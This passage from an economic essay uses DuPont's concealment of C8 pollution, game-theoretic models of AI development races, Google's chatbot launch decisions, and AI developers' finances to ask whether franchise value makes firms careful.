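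Shapira and Zingales also made omissions that work in the opposite direction. They left out any loss of reputation, and their count stops in 2017. In 2023 DuPont and two companies that had taken over parts of its business agreed to pay $1.185 billion to American water systems over C8 and related chemicals. Discounted to 1984, that payment would be worth only about $31 million, and including it would lower the break-even chance to about 14 percent.

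### How likely DuPont was to be caught

No document records how likely DuPont's managers thought they were to be caught. Shapira and Zingales think the managers put the chance below 19 percent, partly because chemical companies rarely reported dangers in those years. In 1991 the EPA offered the companies reduced penalties for reporting late and received 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous fifteen years combined.

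They also argue that the case against DuPont succeeded only because of a series of unlikely events. The case began with the Tennants, a farming family whose cattle died after drinking from a creek near a DuPont landfill. Through a family connection they found Robert Bilott, a lawyer who normally defended chemical companies and knew how to search their records. He obtained candid emails that DuPont's staff had not expected to become evidence. West Virginia's highest court had also just begun to let people sue for the cost of medical monitoring before they became ill.

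Bilott's team used $70 million from the class-action settlement to pay residents $400 each for a blood test and an interview, which produced health data on about 65,000 people. In 2012 an independent panel of scientists used the data to link C8 to six diseases, including kidney and testicular cancer. These findings made the much larger 2017 settlement possible.

If each of these four events had a 50 percent chance and they were independent, the chance of all four would be about 6 percent. The chance of any penalty at all would be higher, because another lawyer or a different discovery might also have exposed DuPont, and the company might have paid a smaller sum if only some of the four had happened.

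DuPont's staff also described C8 as the company's "number one legal issue", which suggests they thought a lawsuit was a real possibility. Shapira and Zingales date this remark to the 1980s in one passage and to the early 1990s in another, so it may not reflect what managers believed in 1984. It is therefore plausible, but not certain, that polluting was the profitable choice.

The delay protected individual managers even more than it protected the company. By 2003, when the press began to cover C8 seriously, 19 of DuPont's 29 directors from 1984 had died or retired. Shapira and Zingales found no coverage linking the other ten to the chemical. The documents do not show that the directors took part in the decision, but the press also did not name the business executives who made it.

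### Why larger profits bought no caution

As in the Boeing example, larger rents don't make a firm more careful if the gain from a shortcut grows with them. This can also happen when the rents come from the dangerous activity itself.

Suppose a firm uses a dangerous chemical to make a popular product. Pausing production to find a safer method would cost it half of one period's margin. Continuing carries a 5 percent chance of losing all future rents, as in the basic example.

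| Margin | Gain from carrying on | Expected loss | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 4.5 | Shortcut |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.25 | Shortcut |

The firm with the higher margin has twice as much to lose, but it also gains twice as much from the shortcut. With these numbers, the expected loss is always 45 percent of one period's margin, so a firm of any size takes a shortcut only if the gain is larger than that.

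DuPont's profits gave it no reason to stop using C8, because the more Teflon earned, the more the company would have lost by giving up a chemical it believed Teflon required.

The incinerator's cost, by contrast, did not depend on how much Teflon earned, so higher profits would have made it a better investment if being caught had threatened those profits. Suppose DuPont had expected that being caught would happen soon and cost it the whole $1.1 billion, as well as the penalties. Then a chance of only about 1.6 percent of being caught would have justified the incinerator.

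Even after the public learned about C8, DuPont kept using it until 2013, then switched to a related chemical called GenX, whose long-term health effects are still uncertain. In 2015 it moved its Teflon business into a new company, Chemours. A judge warned that this would not necessarily free DuPont from its liabilities, but DuPont could now refer reporters' questions about C8 to Chemours.

The DuPont case shows that a valuable franchise and ample money are not enough to make a firm careful when the penalty is small, late and uncertain. A single case can't show whether a poorer company would have behaved better.

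### Hiding the hazard

A firm can protect its rents by removing a hazard or by hiding it. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the public will learn of a hazard, in which case the firm would lose future rents worth 90. Its expected loss is 18. Removing the hazard costs 12 and avoids that loss, leaving the firm 6 better off. Suppressing the evidence costs 7 and cuts the chance of discovery to 5 percent, which reduces the expected loss by 13.5 and leaves the firm 6.5 better off, so it hides the hazard.

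A firm with future rents of 45 would neither remove the hazard nor hide it, because removing it would save the firm only 9 and hiding it only 6.75. The richer firm's larger future rents give it a reason to spend money on secrecy, which does not protect the people at risk.

DuPont took several steps to control what others knew about C8. In 1984 it had employees quietly collect tap water from their homes and from public fountains. Its safety guideline for the community was 1 part per billion, but when tests found higher levels, it raised the guideline to 150. It also switched to an outside laboratory that reported levels about half as high. One of its lawyers held workshops on how to avoid leaving a written record, and in 1994 executives had to return their numbered copies of a memo about C8 for shredding.

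The company also avoided learning more. When its scientists asked for money in 1991 to study the effects of exposure, executives decided to "do the study after we are sued".

American law made this easier. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, which DuPont helped shape, exempted chemicals already in use from testing unless the EPA had evidence of a substantial risk. In practice that evidence had to come from the manufacturers, and those with more profitable chemicals could lose more by reporting it.

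DuPont also had market power as the largest employer around Parkersburg, and this helped it. One employee later said that he "wasn't about to go against the paycheck that supported my family". The Tennants' neighbours shunned them. Victims said that local journalists would not cover the story, and DuPont was the main advertiser in the local media. State regulators with expertise in chemistry had few other places to work if they left government. One who had signed an agreement with DuPont later joined the consulting firm that DuPont hired to carry it out.

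In the PG&E example, a larger penalty made a protected monopoly careful. Shapira and Zingales warn that larger penalties can also make a company try harder to avoid detection. They suggest rewarding employees who report pollution, as the United States already does for those who report fraud against the government. After a 3M employee took concerns to the regulator, 3M announced in a press release that it would stop making C8, which brought the chemical to Bilott's attention. When DuPont lost 3M as its supplier, it began making C8 itself.

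## Races for a single prize

DuPont took risks to keep profits it was already earning. A firm may also take risks to win a prize, meaning a rent it does not yet have, such as the income from being first to sell a new technology. Being careful helps a firm keep the rents it already has, but if that takes time, a rival may win the prize first.

### How a prize changes the basic example

In the basic example, a firm with future rents worth 90 turned down a shortcut that gained 3, because the expected loss was 4.5. Suppose the shortcut also saves time, which adds 2 percentage points to the firm's chance of winning a prize of 200. That adds 4 to the expected gain, for a total of 7, so the firm takes the shortcut. It would now need future rents of more than 140 to refuse, compared with 60 when there was no prize.

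This calculation assumes that the firm would still collect the prize after a disaster. If it would lose the prize as well, the shortcut also puts its existing chance of winning at risk. The table shows what the firm can expect on average for different chances of winning without the shortcut.

| Chance of winning without the shortcut | Average if careful | Average with the shortcut | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
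| 10% | 110 | 111.3 | Shortcut |
| 20% | 130 | 130.3 | Shortcut |
| 33% | 156.7 | 155.6 | Careful |
| 50% | 190 | 187.3 | Careful |

A firm takes the shortcut when its chance of winning is below about 23 percent. Five evenly matched firms, with a 20 percent chance each, would therefore take it, while three, with a 33 percent chance each, would not. A likely winner protects its chance at the prize much as it would protect its franchise, but an outsider has little to lose.

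A large enough prize tempts the three firms too. If it is worth 1,000 and the other two firms stay careful, each firm can expect slightly more with the shortcut (424.2) than without it (423.3). But if all three take the shortcut, none gains an advantage, and all are worse off than if they had all been careful.

### The origin of the AI version

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman applied this reasoning to AI in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes their model. Each team has a capability, which is how fast it could develop the technology without precautions. Precautions slow the team down. Only the winner's precautions affect the chance of a disaster, which would destroy everything of value. The model also includes "enmity", which is how much each team would mind a rival winning.

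A simplified example shows why a close race is dangerous. Suppose the leading team has a capability of 0.8 and its nearest rival 0.6, and each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit. If the rival drops all its precautions, the leader can maintain only 0.2 units of safety without falling behind. If full safety is 1, that leaves an 80 percent chance of disaster.

Adding teams tends to shrink the best team's lead over the second-best. If capabilities fall at random between 0 and 1, that lead averages one-third with two teams and one-sixth with five.

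### How much delay a developer would accept

In that model, the winner takes everything. Li Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, also gave each developer a business that it keeps if a rival wins, so the model includes both a prize and something like franchise value. (Li Gan is an economist at Texas A&M University and did not write the study of Texas thrifts.)

The model covers the period between AI that can automate the engineering of AI systems and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months. A catastrophe during that time would ruin every developer, whichever one caused it. Each developer decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. If a developer goes more slowly, safety research has more time to reduce the danger.

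Finishing early improves a developer's chance of winning the prize but does not guarantee it. With three developers, a one-year lead over the other two, who are tied, raises the chance from 33 to 55 percent.

Gan worked out when a developer would accept one more month of delay. It does so only if the same delay by every developer would cut the hazard by at least

N × r + k × (N − 1) × s

Here N is the number of developers and r is the monthly discount rate. The contest sensitivity, k, measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning. The prize share, s, is the prize as a fraction of the whole industry's final value. Cutting the hazard by 1 percent would raise a 50 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe to about 50.5 percent.

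For example, suppose each of three developers will have a business worth 100 if there is no catastrophe, and one of them will also win a prize of 300. The prize is half of the industry's total value of 600, so s is 0.5. Each developer has a one-in-three chance of winning, so its expected value is 200. With Gan's k of 0.075, a developer that finishes a month earlier raises its chance of winning by about 1.7 percentage points, which is worth 5, or 2.5 percent of its expected value. Getting its money a month sooner is worth another 0.25 percent, for a total of 2.75 percent.

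A firm that slowed down alone would achieve only a third of the hazard reduction that all three firms could achieve together, so it accepts the delay only if the joint reduction is at least three times 2.75 percent, or 8.25 percent.

The next table keeps N, r and k the same but changes the prize share. A lower share means the developers keep more of the industry's future value regardless of who wins, so it can represent more franchise value.

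| Prize share (s) | Size of the prize | Hazard cut needed to accept a month's delay | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No prize | 0.75% | 12% |
| 0.25 | Equal to one developer's business | 4.5% | 49% |
| 0.5 | Three times one developer's business | 8.25% | 75% |
| 0.75 | Nine times one developer's business | 12% | 81% |

In this model, franchise value makes the developers more careful only if it is large compared with the prize. Doubling both the prize and the value of each business would leave s the same and change nothing, much as larger rents made no difference in the Boeing example.

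Without a prize, the risk is still 12 percent, because each developer ignores the losses its speed may impose on the others. Gan compared this with a common rule that sets one speed for all developers to maximise their joint value. Under that rule, they would accept a month's delay for a hazard cut of just 0.25 percent. The period would last 69 months instead of 18, and the risk would be 6 percent.

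In this model, a developer's business means what it will own at the end of the race, excluding its current profits. High margins today would therefore make a developer more careful only if it expected to keep them after losing the race.

### More developers

Gan also changed the number of developers while keeping the prize at three times the value of one developer's business.

| Developers | Hazard cut needed to accept a month's delay | Length of the period | Risk of catastrophe |
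|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 8.25% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 14.6 months | 81% |

An extra developer gives the others one more rival to take the prize from, and it makes each developer responsible for a smaller part of the total danger. With only one developer, the formula gives 0.25 percent, the same as under the common rule, because a monopolist has nobody to race and bears the whole loss to the industry.

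These figures assume that adding developers does not by itself make the industry more dangerous at a given speed. Gan also tried assuming that each new developer adds its own hazard. Each developer may then have less reason to hurry as the number grows beyond three, but the total risk still rose with each one added, from one up to five, because there were more sources of danger.

One developer that slows down alone reduces the risk much less than the common rule would. If one of three developers adopts the rule's very slow pace, the other two cut the share of computing power they spend on research from 50 to 35 percent. The risk falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is about a quarter of the reduction the common rule would bring.

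### If developers published everything

In the model, developers would slow to the pace of the common rule if each immediately published everything it learned about making AI more capable. No developer could then get ahead, so speed would not help anyone win the prize. Each would also have more reason to consider the danger, because its research would move the whole industry forward.

Gan notes that real open-source releases would fall short of this. A developer gets a head start from even a short delay before publishing, and may keep some of its research private. The model also leaves out the possibility that foreign rivals could use what the developer publishes.

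Publishing might also reduce franchise value, since competitors could copy a developer's products and drive down its profits. This makes no difference in the model, where the right pace for the group does not depend on how much the businesses are worth. It could matter in practice if some shortcuts save a fixed amount of money, like the gain of 3 in the basic example.

### What Gan's figures depend on

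The 75 percent risk with three developers is an assumption. Gan took it and the 18 months from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He then chose the contest sensitivity that would make three developers spend half their computing power on research. The model then calculates how the risk changes from that starting point.

If the risk at full speed is lower, at 25 percent, three racing developers need a hazard cut of only 1.7 percent to accept another month's delay. The prize also matters less. Making it independent of speed closes 69 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, instead of 91 percent. If the developers first start counting the harm they do to each other, these shares fall to 20 and 39 percent respectively. Gan cites surveys in which the typical AI researcher puts the risk from AI at 5 to 10 percent. If the risk at full speed were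 below about 12 percent, the developers in the model would race faster than Gan assumed even without a prize.

The model also leaves out harm to anyone except the developers. Even the common rule is therefore designed to protect their businesses, and the pace it allows could be too fast for everyone else.

Gan fixed safety research at 5 percent of each developer's computing power, then tested a rule requiring every developer to devote 25 percent. The risk fell from 75 to 54 percent, but the developers gave up some of the added safety to go faster. With the same 25 percent share and a common rule on speed, the risk was 4 percent. Gan therefore expects safety audits alone, such as those in the White House accord that six companies signed in September 2026, to do little to slow the race.

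### Racing for something not worth winning

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) also found that more firms make a race more dangerous. The firms in their model are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Gan's developers each keep their own computing power when another one joins, but these firms divide a fixed pool of resources. Each firm chooses how much of its share to spend on speed and how much on safety.

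When the same resources are spread over more firms, the firms spend more of them on speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe. Splitting up an industry can therefore make it less safe even if the split brings in no new money.

In the model, each firm can expect to gain from building AGI if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, firms race even though they expect building AGI to leave them worse off. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it "may as well participate".

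For example, suppose AGI has a 60 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, whoever builds it. A firm would lose 100 in a catastrophe and gain 50 if it won the race without one. Its expected loss is 40 if it wins and 60 if a rival wins. The firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, but if somebody is going to, it would rather win, so it keeps racing despite the large potential loss and the poor odds.

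The critical size also determines whether financial slack makes a catastrophe less likely. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. When the number of firms is below the critical size, they also put enough of the extra resources into safety to reduce the risk of catastrophe, but above that size the extra resources increase the risk. Dziuda suggests that a government could limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain.

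The researchers are more hopeful than Gan about what one firm can achieve. In their model, if a firm can convince its rivals that it will go more slowly and spend more on safety, the rivals should slow down too, and all of them may benefit. In Gan's model, rivals may speed up or slow down when one developer holds back a little, depending on how large the prize is compared with their businesses.

### When two firms slow down

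*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race with no finish line or single winner. Two firms earn profits continuously, and each can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. A firm's profits rise as its own technology improves and fall as its rival's improves. Safety research advances at a steady rate. A disaster, which would permanently end both firms' profits, is possible whenever the more advanced firm's technology is ahead of safety research.

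The outcome depends on how dangerous it is to get ahead of safety research:

- If the danger is low, the firms race.
- If it is moderate, they may race or keep to a safe pace, depending on what each expects the other to do.
- If it is high, racing is no longer a stable outcome, but keeping to a safe pace is.

Suppose both firms' profits grow by 10 percent a year if they race, and by 5 percent if they go only as fast as safety research. If racing adds a 3 percent chance of disaster each year, the extra growth outweighs the added risk for both firms, so they race. If racing added 7 percent instead, both would prefer the safe pace.

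Firms also need a reason to keep to the safe pace. In this model, a firm that sped up would gain only a short-lived lead, because its rival would immediately speed up to close the gap. This threat is weaker if firms can hide their progress, since a firm that develops a more capable system in secret may build up a large lead before its rival reacts.

Doubling both firms' profits would not change these results, because the gain from racing is a percentage of profits. The safe pace is easier to sustain when safety research is faster or when the firms care more about later profits (a lower discount rate).

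In an earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) compared two competing firms with a monopolist. In their model, a firm that stops developing its technology can never start again, and the danger comes only from further development. The two competitors always take the technology at least as far as a monopolist would.

Suppose another year of development carries a 4 percent chance of disaster. The extra year would increase a monopolist's profits by 2 percent, so the monopolist stops. A firm with an equally advanced rival could increase its profits by 6 percent, because it would also win some of the rival's customers, so it continues. But if the extra year would raise profits by the same percentage with or without a rival, two firms that can each see whether the other has stopped will go no further than the monopolist.

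Competition can be much more dangerous if a firm takes too long to learn that its rival has stopped. Neither firm may then ever stop, in which case a disaster is certain. The same is true if each firm has too little confidence that the other is rational enough to stop.

### Rushing and waiting

Being first can also be a disadvantage. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, studied when firms would release an AI product whose safety is uncertain. They found that competition can lead firms to release a product too early to gain the advantage of being first, or to wait too long so that a rival can discover the dangers for them.

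Suppose the first firm to release a product bears an expected loss of 5 from unknown flaws, while a firm that waits can learn from its rival's mistakes. If being first is worth 8, both firms rush. If it is worth only 3, each would rather go second, and the product may arrive late or never. A large prize for being first therefore makes rushing a more likely mistake than waiting too long.

Firms are also more likely to rush when they use similar technology. Choi and colleagues found that competition can lead firms to release too early for society, even if they would have chosen the best date had they acted together.

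### An experiment with a race

All these models assume that firms calculate their best choices. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simple race. They recruited participants online and paired them as rival technology companies. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward one and a half.

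| Player's choice | Rival's choice | Player's earnings in the round |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 1 |
| Safe | Unsafe | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | Safe | 2.4 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds, and after the fifth there was a 20 percent chance that each round would be the last. The player who had gone further won a prize of 100, worth £2, and players who tied split it. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

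The prize made a small amount of risk very attractive. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60 percent, two players who always choose Safe tie and earn 59 each. If one of them chooses Unsafe once, that player wins the whole prize with a setback risk of only 6.7 percent, and earns about 103 on average. If both choose Unsafe every time, they also tie, but each earns only about 27 on average.

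The results did not support the researchers' main predictions, which they had registered before collecting data. Players chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90 percent as when it was 60 percent. Their willingness to take risks, measured in a separate gambling task, did not predict their choices in the race.

The researchers added the group with a maximum risk of 10 percent after seeing the first results. In the main sample of 338 participants, this group chose Unsafe in 64 percent of rounds after the first, compared with 56 percent in each of the other groups. A larger possible loss may therefore have made people somewhat more careful, but only up to a point. The difference was no longer statistically significant in regressions that controlled for other factors.

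The researchers then explored what else might explain the choices. The clearest pattern was that players responded to each other. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe roughly doubled if their rival had just chosen it.

Players who were behind also chose Unsafe more often, but the evidence for this is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26 percent. This result was barely statistically significant, and only in the version of the analysis that adjusted for players' first-round choices. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the pattern disappeared or reversed.

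The rules gave trailing players a good reason to take risks. Only a winner could suffer a setback, so a player who was sure to lose could choose Unsafe in every round, earn more and risk nothing. The owners of an insolvent thrift were in a similar position. In a real AI race, however, a developer that hadn't won could still cause a catastrophe that harmed itself and everyone else.

*Information Hazards in AI Races* notes that a competitor that learns it is far behind may also give up and leave the prize to its rival, which lowers the risk. In the experiment, players could not drop out without losing their payment, and the race was short enough for most of them to catch up.

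The experiment matched each player with only one rival, so it could not show whether more competitors would lead to more risk. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had AI language models play the game in groups of up to five. Unsafe choices did not rise steadily with group size, and the pattern differed between models. Some models could repeat the rules but made mistakes when they had to keep track of the race or work out their expected earnings, so their choices may be a poor guide to how a company would respond to more rivals.

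## Google's chatbots before and after ChatGPT

Like the players in the race experiment, Google seems to have taken more risks once a rival had done so. It built chatbots years before most people had used one, but Google kept them from the public. In November 2022 OpenAI, a much smaller company, released ChatGPT, and Google announced a chatbot of its own about ten weeks later.

Google had a great deal to lose. Search and related services brought in about $162 billion in 2022, more than half the revenue of its parent company, Alphabet. Some of that revenue came from market power. A federal court ruled in August 2024 that Google had charged more than the competitive price for text ads and earned monopoly profits, according to extracts in the Justice Department's *United States & Co-Plaintiff States v. Google LLC*. Alba and Nylen (2023) report in *Google and the government agree that it hid its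 AI dominance* that, by the government's figure, Google paid $26 billion in 2021 to be the default search engine on browsers and phones, which gives a rough idea of what its position was worth.

### Meena and LaMDA

Google announced a chatbot called Meena in January 2020. Human judges rated whether each of its replies made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) reported in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* that Meena averaged 79 percent on the two measures, compared with 86 percent for people and 56 percent for the best of the other chatbots. The researchers told the judges to mark factually wrong replies as not making sense, but did not measure accuracy separately. Their standard set of test conversations also left out more demanding factual questions, such as how fast a cheetah runs. In *Towards a Conversational Agent that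 Can Chat About…Anything* (2020), Adiwardana and Luong explained that Google would not release a public demonstration yet because of problems with safety and bias.

Its successor, LaMDA, which Google announced in 2021, was about fifty times as large. In *LaMDA*, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) had people check the model's factual claims and found a known source for 73 percent of the replies that made such claims. One draft reply included the claim that the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne had inspired the painter Joan Miró, although Miró was famous decades before her first solo exhibition. LaMDA then used a search tool to replace the claim.

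Making LaMDA larger improved its conversation but did little for its safety, so Google could not solve the problem with more computing power alone. Training it on people's ratings helped more, but it remained far behind human performance on safety. Thoppilan and colleagues described LaMDA as a recipe for later products rather than a final version. In August 2022, Google began letting some members of the public try a restricted version.

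Two of LaMDA's developers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, left Google in 2021 to start Character.AI. The Wall Street Journal later reported that they had pressed Google to release their chatbot, and that executives had told them at least once that it did not meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. Character.AI released a public chatbot in September 2022.

### "Reputational risk"

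Two weeks after ChatGPT came out, a Google employee asked at a staff meeting whether the company had missed an opportunity with LaMDA. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, answered that Google had to act "more conservatively than a small startup" because of the "reputational risk", according to Entrepreneur, citing CNBC. Gizmodo adds that Dean and Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, worried that a chatbot's mistakes could damage trust in Google's other products, which is almost exactly the franchise-value argument.

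OpenAI could release an unreliable product more easily than Google could. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, warned users that it would be a mistake to rely on ChatGPT for anything important and called it "a preview of progress" (reprinted in Newsio, 2022). People who depend on Google for correct answers might not have accepted the same excuse from Google.

Once a competitor had overtaken them, executives had a motive to describe the delay as responsible. *Google SVP Cautions Against Launching AI Products Too Quickly* (Curry, 2022) reports that James Manyika, another senior executive, also spoke that December of the "extraordinary range of risks" from AI. The Meena announcement is better evidence of Google's earlier thinking because it dates from 2020, before ChatGPT gave executives a reason to justify the delay.

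### The launch of Bard

*Google faces chatbot challenge to search dominance* (Hemmadi, 2022) reported that Google's leaders had declared a "code red" by 21 December 2022, and that one executive told The New York Times the response to chatbots was make or break for the company. Fortune (2023) reported that one AI team was instructed in an internal memo to prioritize a response to ChatGPT.

Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023. An advertisement showed an answer from Bard that wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. Another telescope had taken that picture in 2004. Reuters pointed out the error on 8 February, the day of a Google AI event in Paris. Alphabet's shares fell almost 8 percent that day, reducing its market value by about $100 billion. In staff messages that later became an exhibit in an antitrust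 case (Google, 2023), one employee noted the next day that the shares were still falling. Another wrote that the presentation had not inspired confidence.

That was several times what an airline's shares typically lost after a fatal crash, though Google had only made a mistake about astronomy. The error may have mattered to investors mainly because it convinced them that Google was behind Microsoft, which the day before had shown a new version of its search engine, Bing, with OpenAI's technology. In that case, investors were punishing Google for being slow as well as careless, which would give its managers a reason to hurry. The shares had recovered by May.

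Many employees objected to the launch. At a meeting in March, one asked why search should be the first big use of the technology, when its purpose is to find true information (Elias, 2023, *Google execs tell employees in testy all-hands meeting*). Jack Krawczyk, who led work on Bard, answered that "Bard is not search", but admitted that Google couldn't stop people from using it for search (Fortune, 2023).

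Bloomberg reported in April 2023 that employees testing Bard found serious faults before its release. One warned that Bard's advice on scuba diving could kill someone, and another wrote, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." According to Bloomberg, the head of Google's AI governance group overruled a risk assessment that found Bard was not ready. She replied that she had corrected mistaken assumptions in the assessment and added further risks to it. Vice reported that Google opened Bard to a limited number of users on 21 March, with a warning that it could get things wrong.

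### AI Overviews and Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google then brought the technology into search in May 2024, when it began showing everyone in the United States AI Overviews, which are AI-written summaries above the results. Some early answers advised people to put glue on pizza and to eat a small rock every day. Google restricted the feature but kept it. Liz Reid, the head of search, told staff that Google would not hold back such features because of occasional problems and would keep taking "thoughtful risks" while testing extensively, according to Search Engine Land's *Head of Google Search*.

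In May 2024, Business Insider (2024) reported that Pichai still acknowledged that Google faced a trade-off between speed and responsibility and might sometimes need to slow down. That December, however, he told employees that they needed to "move faster as a company", according to *Google CEO urges employees to move faster and 'stay scrappy'* (Ma, 2024).

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 without a model card, a document that describes a model's abilities and safety tests. It published a six-page card about three weeks later and a fuller one at the end of April. Google said the first release was experimental, although anyone could use it. In August, sixty British politicians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking safety commitments it made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Google replied that it was meeting those commitments and that outside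 testers had examined the model.

The dispute was about when Google published its evidence, and does not show that Google skipped the tests. It does suggest a limit to how much a company's concern for its reputation encourages safe behavior. That concern gives a company less reason to publish a safety report on time than to avoid a ridiculous search result, because millions of people can see the search result but very few notice that the report is late.

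Google is now one of the leading developers and releases new models every few months. It published a model card and a separate safety report for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, the same month it released the model, which was available to paying users in Search on the first day. Google still delays some releases out of caution, but by weeks instead of years. It held back Deep Think, a more powerful mode, for about two weeks of extra safety testing.

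### Reputation, advertising or quality

Google may have been restrained early on because it wanted to protect its reputation, and with it the future rents from search, or because its chatbots weren't good enough. At the search antitrust trial in 2023, the Justice Department argued that Google had held the technology back for fear of losing its monopoly. Alba and Nylen report that Prabhakar Raghavan, who ran search, denied this in court and said that Google had worried about factual errors and offensive replies.

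The government's argument is an example of Arrow's replacement effect, which the economist Kenneth Arrow described in 1962. A monopolist gains less from a new product than a newcomer would, because some of the new sales replace sales it already has. Suppose Google earns 100 a year from search advertising. Chatbots would earn 30 a year in total but would reduce search earnings by 40, because people would see fewer ads.

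| Situation | Search advertising | Google's chatbot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rival, Google waits | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| No rival, Google releases | 60 | 30 | 90 |
| Rival releases, Google waits | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Rival releases, Google releases | 60 | 15 | 75 |

A newcomer with no search business would gain the full 30. Google does better by waiting until a rival releases a chatbot and then releasing its own, and safety plays no part in either decision.

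Google's managers later reasoned this way. In Google meeting notes that became a trial exhibit, one executive said that ideally search would lose no traffic, but that losing it to Gemini was better than losing it to ChatGPT. An internal Google review of how to use Gemini in search listed "Preserve ads revenue" among its principles, along with making a product that people find useful. But both documents were written after ChatGPT's release, so they don't show why Google withheld Meena in 2020.

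The three explanations predict different things.

| Explanation | Products Google would hold back | When it would release them |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation | Any that could embarrass it | When waiting costs more than a likely scandal |
| Search advertising | Those that could replace searches | When a rival releases one anyway |
| Quality | Any that fail its tests | When they pass |

Google's sudden change of course counts against the idea that it had held back its chatbot mainly because of quality. The first version of Bard ran on a smaller version of LaMDA, the model Google had held back, and some of Google's own testers thought Bard unfit for release. Google's papers show that the faults were real, but Google released the chatbot before fixing them. ChatGPT's popularity may have persuaded managers that the public would tolerate more mistakes than they had assumed, so Google may have lowered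 its standard for release rather than improved the product.

The Justice Department argued that Google's speed after Microsoft entered the race showed that it had been holding back. But concern for reputation can also explain that speed. Suppose releasing a chatbot early carries a 5 percent chance of a scandal that would make Google lose a fifth of its franchise, an expected loss of 1 percent. Google would wait a year if it lost nothing by waiting, but would release the chatbot early if waiting meant losing 3 percent of its franchise to a rival.

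Google also withheld a product that posed no obvious threat to search advertising. In May 2022 it announced Imagen, which made pictures from written descriptions, but declined to offer a public demonstration because of the risk of misuse and social bias. Google had also been adding machine learning to search since 2015, according to testimony that Alba and Nylen report, but it kept control of the overall ranking because executives thought it risky to hand that over. Concern for its reputation and real doubts about quality therefore explain the early restraint better than advertising alone. The replacement effect may have made waiting easier to accept, since Google was in no hurry to sell something that might shrink its main business.

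Financial slack explains little of Google's behavior. Alphabet had about $114 billion in cash and securities at the end of 2022, shortly before it released a chatbot that its own staff considered unready.

A single firm gives no comparison group, and the technology was improving quickly, so Google might have released a chatbot in 2023 even without ChatGPT. Microsoft was also very rich, and it put a chatbot into Bing before Google released one. With only a small share of the search market, Microsoft had little search advertising to lose and a lot to win. Character.AI comes closest to a direct comparison, because some of the same engineers released similar technology there after leaving Google, when they no longer had a search business to protect. But they had left partly because they wanted to release it, so the difference may be due to the people as much as to the firm.

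## What AI developers have to lose and how they have behaved

Google had a search business to protect when it held back its chatbots. OpenAI and Anthropic sell only AI, so whatever franchise value they have must come from AI.

Both companies have a lot of revenue, but that doesn't mean they earn rent. Suppose a developer charges $10 for work that uses $4 of computing power, leaving a margin of $6. If it must also spend $7 per sale on training its next model to keep customers from leaving for a better one, it loses $1 and earns no rent. Even a developer that does earn rent has little franchise value if a rival can take that rent away next year.

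### What the developers earn

OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Its operating loss was $10.9 billion, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), so it spent about $2.09 for every dollar it took in. Both figures are unaudited and come from people who described a presentation to investors. In 2025, OpenAI spent $34 billion against revenue of $13 billion, or about $2.60 per dollar, according to Stan's *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (2026). Those figures come from the Financial Times, which saw audited accounts.

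Anthropic is much closer to breaking even. In the third quarter of 2026 it had revenue of about $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, so it spent about $1.03 for every dollar of revenue. Its net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of the year got more attention in news reports, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge, recorded because notes that investors could convert into shares gained value as the company did. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026) puts the operating loss for those six months at $693 million.

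Advertising, by contrast, pays for Google's and Meta's AI. Neither company publishes the profit or loss on its AI models separately. Elon Musk's xAI also has a richer parent, his rocket company SpaceX, which bought it in February 2026. Bloomberg reported earlier, unaudited figures for xAI alone.

| Developer | Revenue | Operating profit or loss | Valuation | Other business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
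| OpenAI | $10 billion (Q3 2026, unaudited) | −$10.9 billion | $1.25 trillion (November 2026) | None |
| Anthropic | $17 billion (Q3 2026, unaudited) | −$0.6 billion | $1.3 trillion (November 2026) | None |
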